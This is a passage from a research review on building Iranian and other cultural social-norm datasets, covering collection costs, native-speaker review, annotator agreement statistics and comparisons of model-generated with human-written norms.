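Yoo and colleagues tested what the curriculum contributed by training the same small model on several datasets. On CLIcK, a test of knowledge about Korea, accuracy rose from 0.587 to 0.636 with questions and answers generated without the curriculum, and to 0.662 when the same process used the curriculum. The corresponding scores on KorNAT were 0.679, 0.736 and 0.744. The curriculum accounts for about a third of the gain on CLIcK but only about an eighth of the gain on KorNAT, which includes the survey of opinions. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the source, since a curriculum contains more facts about a country than evidence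 of what its people think.

The questions are mainly about geography, history, climate, the economy and politics. When a curriculum covers behaviour, it states official ideals. It may teach that men and women should share housework equally without mentioning who does the cooking at Chuseok, the Korean harvest festival. On controversial topics, the researchers had the answers follow the curriculum's framing instead of settling the controversies themselves. That is defensible for South Korea, where experts and the public take part in curriculum revisions. In Iran, the same policy would probably produce a corpus that presents the headscarf as something all Iranians agree on.

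### Helping people notice their own norms

None of these sources is good at capturing rules so familiar that nobody mentions them. Even native speakers who are trying to write about their culture find this hard. *Global PIQA* encouraged contributors to include local customs, foods and traditions, and 141 of the 146 groups reported doing so, but general examples still far outnumbered local ones in many languages. Local examples made up only 59.9% of the final set, even though the organizers selected them first when choosing 100 examples per language. Part of the reason is that the original task was to write about the physical properties of objects, which are much the same everywhere.

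People notice a rule most easily when someone breaks it, but those who have always lived among people who follow it rarely see that happen. Kostiuk and colleagues give the example of an American who moves to Denmark and discovers that people avoid small talk on public transport. A Dane who has never chatted to a stranger on a bus may never have put this rule into words. Asking "What would surprise an outsider?" prompts the Dane to imagine a newcomer's mistake. Asking "When would it be fine?" can then bring out exceptions, such as when the train is late.

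ScopeBench used a question of this kind, asking people in 49 countries for rules that outsiders might not know. The question works better if it says where the outsider comes from. An Iranian asked what would surprise a German guest might describe *taarof*, the custom of politely refusing an offer before accepting it, but would have to look for finer differences if the guest were Afghan.

Outsiders' own accounts are less useful to collect. CultureBank, a dataset drawn from TikTok and Reddit, contains many posts about culture shock. When Yoo and colleagues trained their model on it, the model's score rose slightly on CLIcK, from 0.587 to 0.611, but fell on KorNAT, from 0.679 to 0.655. They suspect that such posts reflect how foreigners see a culture more than how its members think. What surprises outsiders is a good starting point for finding norms, but native speakers still have to explain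 what the norms are.

Questions about outsiders tend to bring out unusual norms, so a team also needs prompts for the norms that Iranians share with everyone else. Parents spend years correcting their children, so "What do you tell a child not to do at the table?" should bring out rules that foreigners would not find strange. One group of contributors to *Global PIQA* spent a month adapting sentences that their family and friends had said, and another read its examples aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded realistic.

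### What human collection costs

The projects report their costs in different ways, but the figures are good enough for a rough comparison:

| Source | People | Output | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadallah and colleagues | 26 writers | 3,482 items | Four days' wages each, at the minimum rate for data entry in their country |
| Al Kautsar and colleagues | 26 annotators | 3,471 dialogues in two varieties | About $10,000 in total, or $2.90 per dialogue |
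| Takeshita and Rzepka | Crowd workers | 77,896 examples | At least 1,000 yen an hour |
| Lee and colleagues | 34 revisers and 6,174 respondents | About 4,000 survey questions | 4,000 won to revise a question and an average of 241 won per reply |

Writing items takes little labor. ArabCulture took 104 paid working days, including the time writers spent checking each other's work, which comes to about 33 finished items a day. At that rate, a corpus the size of ISN would take about 51 working days.

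The KorNAT survey was expensive because each question received so many replies. With 219 replies at 241 won each, a question cost about 53,000 won, or 40 dollars at 1,300 won to the dollar. This was 13 times the cost of the first revision, and it comes to about 160,000 dollars for the whole set. Respondents over 60 received 340 won per reply, more than twice as much as those in their twenties and thirties, but the team still could not recruit enough older respondents.

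Existing material saves the cost of writing but still has to be checked. Volunteers also save money. More than 350 researchers wrote for *Global PIQA* in return for co-authorship, which gave them a reason to work carefully, but a corpus written entirely by language researchers will cover universities better than farms. Having a model write the drafts saves less than one might expect. Two of the groups that tried it kept only 14.6% and 22.0% of the drafts, so someone would have had to read between 455 and 685 drafts to get 100 usable examples.

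A team covering one culture would therefore do well to pay people to write norms first and keep any survey small. At KorNAT's rates, having 219 people judge each of ISN's 1,699 records would cost about $69,000, while the 4,000 judgements on disputed records suggested earlier would cost about $740.

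## How native speakers review and label the norms

Native speakers have to turn candidate norms into records that other people can rely on, whoever wrote the candidates. They reject bad candidates, edit those that are nearly right, label the norms, add what is missing and check translations. Papers often call all of this "human validation", but the tasks need different instructions.

For ISN, Saffari and colleagues removed 29% of Claude's 2,100 candidate norms, leaving 1,500. Reviewers added 199 more, bringing the corpus to 1,699, so only about 12% of the final records came from them.

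The online documentation, *Iranian Social Norm Dataset (ISN)*, by hamidds (a username), lists three reasons for removing a candidate: it was irrelevant, repetitive or nonsensical. Falsehood could hardly be a reason, because a candidate such as "Smoking in a mosque" makes no claim about Iran until someone labels it. PSN's candidates did make claims, because they came with Claude's labels. The team discarded those labels for ISN, so the accuracy of the corpus came to depend almost entirely on the new labels.

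Finishing the editing before labelling starts helps ensure that reviewers label the same norms. In *VIDEONORMS*, Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three people per country edit and label norms from American and Chinese television clips in one pass. Some reviewers labelled differently worded norms, so the team could compare labels only where reviewers had settled on the same norm.

Translation can also change a label. One ISN record concerns a woman "lacking hijab completely" in the street, which is labeled taboo. Without the word "completely", the English version might also cover a loosely worn scarf, which the reviewers could have judged differently. The ISN team had professionals translate the norms, then checked the translations by hand. A stricter check would be to have a bilingual Iranian label the English version without seeing the Farsi label. If the two labels differ, the translation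 may have lost some of the meaning.

### When reviewers can see the model's label

In PSN, two reviewers assessed each sample together with Claude's label, and a third resolved their disagreements. In ISN, three people labelled every record independently, without seeing the model's labels, and the majority decided the final label.

PSN's procedure takes less work because the third person reviews only disputed records, but it doesn't catch errors that the first two both miss. Suppose that Claude mislabels 100 records and each of the first two reviewers misses 30 of the errors. If they miss errors independently, about 9 will get past both of them. If the same borderline records mislead them both, all 30 will get past them, and the third reviewer will see none of these. Showing the reviewers Claude's label makes shared mistakes more likely because it biases both of them toward the same answer.

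Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how AI suggestions affect the labels people choose. They gave crowd workers 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 vaccination in New York and asked them which of 20 themes applied. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without seeing any suggestions, the crowd chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had proposed. When workers could see the proposals, they chose 81–87% of them, even when told that the proposals came from an AI. Workers also spent longer on each excerpt with suggestions (66 to 79 seconds) than without them (54 seconds), although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

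GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers but rose to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. Labels that lean towards one model will probably also favor similar models, since GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided workers.

Native speakers judging their own customs are probably less swayed by suggestions than crowd workers applying an unfamiliar list of themes. Still, removing Claude's labels may partly explain why the share of "expected" records fell from 51.5% in PSN to 44.9% in ISN, although the team also changed the records themselves.

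### How far ISN's reviewers agreed

Independent labels also make agreement worth measuring. A raw percentage flatters the reviewers, because people who choose labels at random will sometimes coincide. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

*P* is the share of reviewer pairs that agree, averaged over the records. Three reviewers form three pairs, so a record scores 1 if all three agree, 1/3 if the vote is two to one, and 0 if they choose three different labels. *Pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, calculated as the sum of the squared label shares. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

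ISN's kappa is 0.56. Its final labels are 44.9% expected, 31.1% normal and 24.0% taboo, which gives

Pₑ = 0.449² + 0.311² + 0.240² ≈ 0.36
P = 0.36 + 0.56 × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.72

Two reviewers therefore agreed on roughly 72% of the records. The figure is approximate because *Pₑ* should be calculated from the individual votes, and ISN's published columns contain only one final label per record.

A dataset with published votes suggests that using the final labels to calculate *Pₑ* causes little error. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) presents MuDAS, a collection of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist. All three answered yes for 24.3% of the comments, two for 18.1%, one for 16.1% and none for 41.6%. These votes give a kappa of 0.53, which changes by less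 than 0.01 when *Pₑ* is calculated from the final labels instead.

The comparison also shows why raw agreement can mislead. Pairs of MuDAS annotators agreed on 77% of the comments, more than ISN's reviewers did, but their kappa is slightly lower because, with only two labels, chance alone would have produced 51% agreement.

Saffari and colleagues also report agreement by label: 76% for taboo, 58% for expected and 38% for normal. These look like shares of records but are probably kappas. The documentation gives the overall kappa as "56%", and the average of the three figures, weighted in the standard way by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the label's share, is also 0.56. On this reading, the probability that a second reviewer confirms the first one's label is *p* + (1 − *p*)κ:

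| Label | Share of records | Kappa | Probability that a second reviewer agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 24.0% | 0.76 | 82% |
| Expected | 44.9% | 0.58 | 77% |
| Normal | 31.1% | 0.38 | 57% |

When one reviewer chose "normal", another chose a different label more than 40% of the time. A model's low score on "normal" is partly due to reviewers' inconsistent labeling.

The same figures show that most disagreements were between expected and normal. Of the 28% of pairs that disagreed, these accounted for about 19 percentage points, compared with 7 for normal and taboo and only 1.5 for the opposite labels, expected and taboo. Saffari and colleagues also found that most disagreements were between expected and normal, though by a smaller margin (21 of 38 percentage points). Fleiss' kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. If disagreements between expected and taboo counted double,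 the result would be about 0.66.

This also limits the effect of a gap in the ISN paper, which gives no rule for records that received three different labels and so have no majority. Each such record contains one expected–taboo pair among its three pairs of labels. If expected–taboo pairs make up 1.5% of all pairs, at most about 4% of the records, or some 75, can be three-way splits. This estimate assumes that the votes were distributed like the final labels. Labeling these records "normal" as a compromise would be a poor solution, because that label would then also mean "the reviewers could not agree". It would be better to discuss them or drop them from the test.

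Kappa has its own weakness when one label dominates. For *Best Partner*, a Chinese workplace drama, Varimalla and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66 for whether characters followed or broke a norm, but 0.95 on an alternative measure that assumes each label is equally likely by chance. If both figures describe the same votes, the annotators agreed in about 97% of pairs. Roughly 96% of their votes were for the same label, however, so chance alone would have produced 93% agreement. ISN's labels are balanced enough to avoid this problem, and the alternative measure would give it about 0.58.

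### Whom three reviewers represent

Kappa measures how much the reviewers agree, not how well they represent the country. ISN's three reviewers were Muslim university students living abroad, two men and one woman. People with so much in common could agree on every record and still be wrong about how villagers or Christian families would judge it.

One reply is that reviewers are informants rather than a sample of opinion. If a label records what people in a society expect of one another, a man can know what Iranians expect of women, just as an atheist can know how to behave in a mosque. This argument largely holds for norms that everyone knows. It is weaker for the 158 ISN records that specify a religion, some of which concern Christians, Jews or Zoroastrians, and for the seven that specify an ethnic group, because the reviewers may know these norms only as outsiders.

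The number of reviewers matters as well. Suppose that 70% of Iranians would label an act "taboo" and the rest would label it "normal". The probability that a majority of three randomly chosen Iranians would say "taboo" is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

If 70% of Iranians said "taboo", the majority of a random panel of five would agree with them 84% of the time. If 90% said "taboo", a panel of three would do so 97% of the time. Small panels are therefore reliable for norms that nearly everyone agrees on but unreliable for divided ones, even when the panel is chosen at random. ISN's panel was not.

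Saffari and colleagues note that agreement in their panel differed by gender, but the panel had only one woman, so the difference could reflect either gender or her individual habits. MuDAS also had two men and one woman for each dialect. Its Egyptian annotators labelled between 32% and 36% of comments sexist, while the Moroccans ranged from 33% to 55%. Because the spreads differed so much despite the same gender balance, individual differences must matter. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) cites supporting research, which found that models that use information about annotators often gain more from learning each person's habits than from learning patterns shared by a demographic group.

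Adding one woman to a three-person panel does not give women much influence over the labels either, because two men who agree can outvote her. This matters most for the 161 records that specify gender. Khorramrouz, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2023) chose Iranian women as annotators for *For Women, Life, Freedom*, a study of what Persian-language Twitter users wrote about gender equality after Mahsa Amini died in police custody. A norm corpus could also have women label the norms about women and keep a mixed panel for the rest.

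Projects differ on whether to include people who live abroad. Bazaid and Zubiaga at first recruited by residence alone. Their pilot included some people whose labels differed sharply from the others', among them a foreign national and a citizen born and living outside the region. The team then required nationality, birthplace and current residence all to match the country. Varimalla and colleagues went further and chose annotators who had grown up with one language, had always lived in the country and described themselves as monocultural. Either rule would have excluded all three ISN reviewers.

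Strict selection rules keep out people whose knowledge may be out of date, but they can also remove legitimate variety. A person whose answers differ from the panel's may be mistaken or may belong to a group that the panel lacks. Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*, even checked that candidates' surnames were common in the culture. One norm they give as an example is that wine is an unsuitable gift in Iran, one of their 17 countries. An Armenian Iranian might well disagree, but the surname check could exclude that person.

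A team could test how living abroad affects reviewers' judgments. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr and Heidariasl, 2025), a study of *taarof*, tested 11 native speakers of Persian, 11 heritage speakers (who typically grow up with the language in an emigrant family) and 11 people who were not Iranian. Having a few people in Iran relabel 200 of ISN's records would show whether students abroad judge them differently. A simpler precaution is to ask reviewers how well they know each norm. *CulturalTeaming* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked its question writers how familiar they were with the culture and how common the norm was. A Muslim reviewer could then mark a Zoroastrian custom as unfamiliar instead of casting a vote that counts as much as any other.

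### One label or every vote

Majority voting gives each record one answer, which makes scoring simple but hides disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, warns that the majority can outvote minority views and, on complex tasks, experts. In a norm corpus, the annotators with minority views may also be the experts. For example, a Zoroastrian annotator would know the most about Zoroastrian weddings but would probably be outvoted on a question about them.

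Whether a minority vote is worth keeping depends on why reviewers disagree. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that better design could resolve, such as confusion over vague instructions, from disagreement that reflects real differences between people. ISN probably has both kinds. Some reviewers may have read the definition of "normal" differently, while others may have known different families.

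MuDAS shows how to estimate how much disagreement comes from carelessness. Its annotators answered hidden test items with clear answers and got 98.3% right on average. They also labelled 96 comments a second time, in a later batch, and gave the same answer for 93.4% of them. Two people with identical views and the same amount of inconsistency would therefore agree about 93% of the time. Pairs actually agreed 77% of the time, so most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in judgement. Having each of ISN's reviewers label 100 records twice would have added only 300 judgements to about 5,100, and it would have shown whether the same reviewer's use of "normal" varied.

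Published votes also make a model's errors easier to interpret. GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller Arabic models trained on MuDAS made errors on 30–45% of the comments that split the annotators, compared with 9–23% of the unanimous ones. On a split comment, a randomly chosen annotator also disagrees with the majority a third of the time, so an error rate of 30–45% is close to an individual annotator's. Errors on unanimous comments are more serious. Bazaid and Zubiaga looked at 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly called sexist but both smaller models judged correctly. Of these, 35 were religious or modesty advice. All three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 as not sexist, while one annotator had labelled each of the other 12 as sexist. With only the majority labels, all 35 would look like the same kind of mistake.

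A model can also learn from the annotators' individual votes. With "soft labels", a comment that two of three annotators called sexist has a training target of two thirds instead of "yes". A "perspectivist" model predicts each annotator's answer. In MuDAS, neither method clearly changed how often models matched the majority. Soft labels mostly brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. No method reliably identified which comments people would dispute.

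Keeping every vote does not guarantee that a model will represent dissenters well. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on a large collection of datasets and found that they predicted people who tended to agree with others better than they predicted dissenters, whose views were the main reason for keeping the votes.

As a compromise, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping annotators who tend to give the same labels and taking a majority within each group. For a norm corpus, this could reveal, for example, a religious and a secular view of the same act without anyone defining the groups in advance. It needs far more people than ISN had, since three reviewers can form at most one pair, with one person left over.

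The strongest reason to keep votes in a corpus like ISN is that they allow a fairer test. With three extra columns, users could score models on unanimous records alone or give partial credit for a minority answer. Privacy is a reasonable objection, because anyone who knew the panel could recognize the only woman from a column marked "female", and an Iranian may not want her opinions on alcohol, dress and religion, which some records cover, to be published. The team could avoid most of the risk by publishing only the number of votes each label received.

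### Correct norms and missing norms

No method of counting reviewers' votes can add a norm that was never proposed, and Varimalla and colleagues describe their method as focused on "correctness rather than coverage". In a pilot, they asked people to write norms for the television clips from scratch, but the work was slow, and so many norms could apply that annotators often chose different ones. They therefore had Gemini 2.0 Pro propose norms for 15-second clips, and three people from the relevant country corrected each proposal.

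The corrections were extensive, especially for China. The table gives the share of entries that annotators changed:

| Part of the record | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 5.0% | 56.8% |
| Wording of the norm | 17.0% | 57.9% |
| Whether the character followed or broke it | 13.6% | 26.3% |
| Evidence from speech | 23.4% | 64.5% |

Without review, the Chinese half would have been much worse than the American half, which is a good argument for native reviewers. Varimalla and colleagues concede that Gemini's proposals may still have influenced the result, but point to the high edit rates as a sign that the annotators worked independently. Those rates offer some reassurance about errors, but not about norms that Gemini failed to notice. For example, an annotator who rewrites a norm about greetings is still writing about greetings, even if who sits down first is the more interesting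 part of the scene.

Filtering for agreement can narrow coverage further. All three annotators disagreed on 8.2% of the American items and 40.8% of the Chinese ones, and the team left these out of its benchmark. When the vote was two to one, it recruited two more people and kept the item only if both sided with the majority. The benchmark contains 542 of the original 1,011 items. Requiring agreement makes its answers more trustworthy but favours norms that are easy to recognize and put into words.

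Qiu and colleagues used a looser rule for CASA, a benchmark testing whether AI agents that shop or browse forums notice norm violations, such as giving a clock as a present in China. Three native speakers from each country marked each proposed norm "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure", and the team removed it only if at least two chose "incorrect". A norm therefore stayed in if all three were unsure, or if each gave a different answer. ScopeBench required two of three reviewers to confirm a norm, so it would have dropped the norm in both cases.

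A lenient rule suits candidates that people will review again, but in a finished test, a norm that nobody could confirm should not count against a model. The difference may have mattered little in CASA, where agreement was 0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. But the native speakers saw only norms that had already passed checks by GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus and a manual comparison with Google results. Those checks make agreement easier, and a custom that nobody has written about online could fail them before reaching a native speaker. Qiu and colleagues also excluded norms that people within a country dispute, which leaves out another part of the country's social life.

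Reviewers can improve coverage if the team explicitly asks them to. Khorramrouz and colleagues had the women who labelled their tweets also suggest search keywords, so the women influenced which tweets were collected. In a norm corpus, a reviewer who has just labelled 50 norms about weddings is well placed to name any that are missing.

People who have not seen the corpus can then test its coverage. A team might ask ten Iranians to write ten norms each about visiting relatives, and check how many of the 100 are already in the corpus. If 60 are, the corpus covers about 60% of the norms that come to mind on that topic, with a margin of error of at least ten percentage points. The team could then send the other 40 for review.

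## Machine-generated and human-written norms compared

Having ten Iranians write norms and checking whether the corpus contains them compares people with a model on coverage, which reviewers can do least to improve. Researchers have also compared the two more directly by counting errors, asking people to rate human-written and machine-generated material, and training the same classifier on each. The material is usually questions or conversations, so the results apply only in part to a norm corpus. The comparisons from 2023 and 2024 also used models that have long been superseded, so their percentages are outdated, but new studies could easily repeat the confounds in their designs.

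### Indonesian and Sundanese questions from one list of concepts

In *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) had people and a model write multiple-choice questions about daily life from the same list of concepts. The questions were in Indonesian and in Sundanese, a regional language of Indonesia with 34 million speakers. The list had 750 concepts, 150 each for food, places, culture, history and activities. Six native speakers of each language wrote about 1,500 questions, two for each concept. GPT-4 Turbo produced 1,063 questions in Indonesian and 1,183 in Sundanese, after filtering.

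The team then read 300 of the generated questions in each language and counted every error, even typos. By this standard, 69% of the Indonesian questions and 51% of the Sundanese ones were free of errors. Most of the errors were in the language. In Indonesian, 17% of the questions had typos or similar errors and 11% were not fluent, while only 3% had a problem with context. In Sundanese, 8% had a problem with context, and GPT-4 Turbo switched to Indonesian in 7% of the questions and 32% of the sets of answer options. The figures therefore reflect the model's command of Sundanese more than its knowledge of Sundanese life. A team generating norms in Kurdish or Baluchi might similarly find the model switching to Farsi.

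There are no equivalent percentages for the human-written questions. Reviewers had already sent faulty ones back to their writers for correction, so the study compares unedited machine output with edited human work.

The difference in depth is clearer. Given *kerupuk* (crackers), a human writer asked about *kerupuk rambak*, a particular kind, while GPT-4 Turbo asked for the main ingredient of crackers. The human questions contained 8,596 different words and the generated ones 6,677, partly because the human set was about a third larger.

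People had also made the model's task easier by choosing the concepts. GPT-4 Turbo had less help in a separate experiment, where it had to adapt questions from an English dataset to Indonesia and find local replacements for concepts such as snow. Reviewers judged 96% of the Indonesian concepts in the test portion to be real and relevant. But the model used the Komodo dragon very often as a replacement, for the beaver among others. A model that lists norms without being given topics may similarly repeat one emblematic custom in place of many ordinary ones.

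### Synthetic conversations as training data

Another way to compare the two kinds of material is to train the same small model on each and test both versions on human-written examples. *SocialDial* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this with conversations that follow or break Chinese norms. Chinese graduate students wrote 1,563 of them and ChatGPT wrote 4,870. Raters found most of the synthetic conversations as natural and coherent as the human ones. But classifiers trained only on synthetic conversations did poorly on human ones, while adding synthetic conversations to the human training data helped.

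Much the same team repeated the exercise with more synthetic data. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RENOVI*, had 512 human dialogues and 8,746 from ChatGPT. They trained BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, on three tasks. It had to say which of seven categories an utterance belonged to (such as a request, an apology or a greeting), whether the utterance followed or violated the norm, and whether a violation would have serious consequences. The table gives F1 scores on about 150 human dialogues that the team had held back:

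| Task | About 300 human dialogues | 8,746 synthetic dialogues | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm category | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Followed or violated | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Impact of a violation | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The 300 human dialogues were far more useful than the 8,746 synthetic ones for norm categories. The two sets were equally useful for violations, and mixing them did not improve BERT's results for impact. The improvement in categories came entirely from recall, which rose from 0.49 to 0.83. Precision fell from 0.54 to 0.47 as the classifier raised more false alarms.

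Several things besides the source could explain the poor result for synthetic data. The same 15 people wrote the human dialogues for training and testing, which gave the human training set an advantage unrelated to Chinese norms. The mix of topics also differed, with criticism making up 24% of the synthetic norm labels, more than twice its share in the human data. ChatGPT labelled its own dialogues, and people checked only 500 of them. The checkers failed to agree on the labels in 186 of those (37%), compared with 97 of the 512 human dialogues (19%). Retraining on a few hundred synthetic dialogues relabelled by people would show how much of the poor result came from the labels.

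Annotators judged 87% of ChatGPT's rewordings of norm-breaking utterances to be effective, compared with 96% of the human ones. But when Zhan and colleagues plotted 200 synthetic and 200 human-written dialogues by meaning, the synthetic ones formed tighter clusters, which suggests they were less varied. A reviewer who sees one item at a time will not notice this, because each item can be good on its own.

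### NormBank's situations: correct but typical

Raters sometimes score machine-written items higher than human-written ones. Ziems and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 a setting, a behaviour and a label, and prompted it to write situations in which the label would hold, as their annotators had done for NormBank. Raters judged 61% of GPT-3's situations correct, compared with 55% of the human ones. They judged that 95% of GPT-3's situations made sense, meaning that all the conditions could be true at once, compared with 82.5% of the human ones.

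If the raters saw 300 situations of each kind, the six-point difference in correctness has a margin of error of about eight points, so it may be due to chance. The annotators also had a harder task than GPT-3. They were instructed to find unusual circumstances, and they earned a bonus for adding constraints, which gave them more chances to make mistakes. GPT-3 tended to describe typical situations and leave out details. For example, it generated a norm that a homeowner is expected to leave the gate open in the backyard, without giving a reason. The output of a smaller model trained on NormBank included the detail that the owner might be working outside.

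Correctness therefore means little without some measure of difficulty. "Customers drink coffee in a café" is correct but too easy to be much use as a test item. Ziems and colleagues suggest that a mixture of methods may be best for extending NormBank.

### Predicting what Americans think

Newer models predict typical norms very accurately, at least for the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* compares four models from 2025 with the 555 Americans who had rated its scenarios. Each model predicted the average rating of each scenario on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, closer than any participant. When predictions were rounded to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, the four models were more accurate than 96.0% to 99.6% of participants.

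The comparison is not quite fair to the participants, because they rated how appropriate they themselves found each behaviour, while the models were told to predict the average rating. A participant with unusual views would count as inaccurate even if she knew exactly what her neighbours thought. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, a follow-up from 2026, removes this problem by comparing six models with 320 people who also estimated the averages. The models still clearly beat the average person. Many of the people gave extreme estimates, as though everyone considered a behaviour simply right or wrong.

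The models' errors are more alike than people's. Americans rated reading in church 6.4 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7, and the predictions from Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also too low. Perhaps the models interpreted the scenario as reading a novel, while the Americans thought of hymns and scripture. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two of the four models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60.

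Shared errors limit what a team gains by asking several models. If *n* sources are equally accurate and their errors correlate at *r*, averaging them leaves this fraction of a single source's typical error:

√(r + (1 − r) / n)

The four models' errors correlated at about 0.5 on average, so averaging the models would leave 79% of the error, and adding more similar models would never bring it below 71%. Averaging four people whose errors were unrelated would leave 50%, and averaging sixteen would leave 25%. Consistent with this, the follow-up study found that combining models helped little, combining people helped a great deal, and combining people with models worked substantially better than using either alone.

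### Predicting how 90 societies differ

A model can do well on every country's norms without knowing much about any country in particular, because most norms are similar everywhere. It helps to split a society's average rating of a behaviour into two parts:

rating = average over all societies + this society's deviation from it

A model that had learned only the judgments societies share, and not how they differ, would still rate shouting at a funeral as worse than laughing at a party, and would look accurate on each country separately. The test that Eriksson and colleagues published in September 2026 also measures how well models capture the differences. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating of 150 scenarios in each of 90 named societies, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and compared the estimates with the survey.

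The models' estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 across scenarios within a society, depending on the model, but at only 0.23 to 0.33 across societies for a single scenario. The estimates also varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did. A society's survey average typically differed from the scenario's overall average by about 0.6 points, while the models' estimates typically differed by less than 0.3.

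Noise in the survey explains only a little of this. After correcting for it, the team estimated the correlations at 0.26 to 0.40 and the models' variation between countries at 47% to 54% of the real variation. Within a society, the models spread their ratings across situations 33% to 58% more widely than the respondents did, so a general tendency to avoid strong answers doesn't explain the small differences between countries either.

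The comparison with individuals also gave different results from the American study. On average over the 90 societies, GPT-5.4 was closer to a society's view than 46% of its respondents, and Claude Opus 4.6 was closer than 82%. These shares varied widely between societies, from 2% to 92% for GPT-5.4 and from 17% to 99% for Claude. The models and the rating scale differ from those in the American study, but a user cannot assume that a model that does well on American norms will also do well on those of other countries.

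All four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than the respondents did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average, so a model used to build a norm corpus may label too many behaviours as taboo. When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and Claude's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia.

Ignorance of non-Western countries does not fully explain the weakness, since the models recovered 26% to 44% of what set Asian societies apart from the average but only 18% to 29% for Western ones. Moral values may follow a different pattern. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports on a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

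The survey is an imperfect standard. It used convenience samples, 70% of the respondents were students, and the average age was 28. But the students' average responses were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. Models newer than these four were already available when the study appeared and may do better.

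### What changed with local-language prompts

For their local-language test, Eriksson and colleagues used 30 scenarios, and Iran was among the 16 societies. Variation here means the differences between societies in the models' estimates, as a share of the measured ones:

| Model | Variation, English prompts | Variation, local language | Correlation, English prompts | Correlation, local language |
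|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 72% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 82% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 58% | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Two of the models' estimates gained much more variation than accuracy. To find out why, the team asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Using each country's own language nearly doubled the variation in Claude's estimates, from 41% to 80% of the measured variation. But Claude recovered about 40% of each real difference either way, so most of the added variation didn't match the real differences. GPT-5.4 and Gemini improved, but within the margin of error, and GPT-5 became slightly worse.

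For a team working on Iran, this suggests trying Farsi prompts without assuming the output is accurate just because it looks more Iranian. A norm can differ from the American one and still not reflect what Iranians think.

The models were also poor at judging which norms had changed. For 26 societies, the researchers had a survey from about twenty years earlier, and they asked the models to estimate ratings for both periods. Excluding listening to music on headphones, where the change is well known, three models' predicted changes had practically no correlation with the measured ones. For Gemini, the correlation was 0.35. A model may therefore propose a rule that people no longer follow.

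### Facts from Wikipedia and stories about India

When models write about a culture rather than estimate ratings, the evidence depends on what material they are given. *CultureSynth* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave its models Wikipedia pages as sources. GPT-4 suggested detailed topics and keywords for seven languages, a program retrieved matching pages, and language models extracted facts from the pages and turned those facts into 19,360 questions with answers.

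Two native speakers of each language checked 120 of the pairs. They found 95.8% of the questions clear and 98.8% of the answers good. Only 83.9% of the questions related to a particular culture, and the share was lowest for Korean (67.3%) and Arabic (71.4%). The high score for answers means less than it appears to, because the checkers compared the answers with Wikipedia. Retrieval kept the model close to its source, but Wikipedia covers law and literature more fully than everyday etiquette, such as who should pour the tea.

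Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, studied what models write without such support. Six models wrote 540 stories set in particular parts of India, and 108 people with experience of those places marked anything that misrepresented their culture. They found at least one problem in 88% of the stories and marked 2,925 passages, more than five per story. An earlier story, one of those the team used to develop its categories, presented *khakhra*, a Gujarati snack that people usually buy ready to eat, as a freshly cooked breakfast.

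The 88% figure calls for caution because the categories include spelling mistakes and plot gaps as well as clichés and false customs, and the annotators were looking for faults. All the stories came from models, and Indian readers would find faults in stories by Indian writers too, especially writers from another region.

More surprisingly, the models could often at least recognize the right custom but still got it wrong in stories. When the team turned the marked passages into questions, the models answered 76.9% of them correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. A norm record has fewer details than a story, so there are fewer chances for this kind of mistake. But if a team asks a model to write scenarios or dialogues around its norms, as several projects have done, people should check the added details as well as the norm.

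### What this suggests about generated norms

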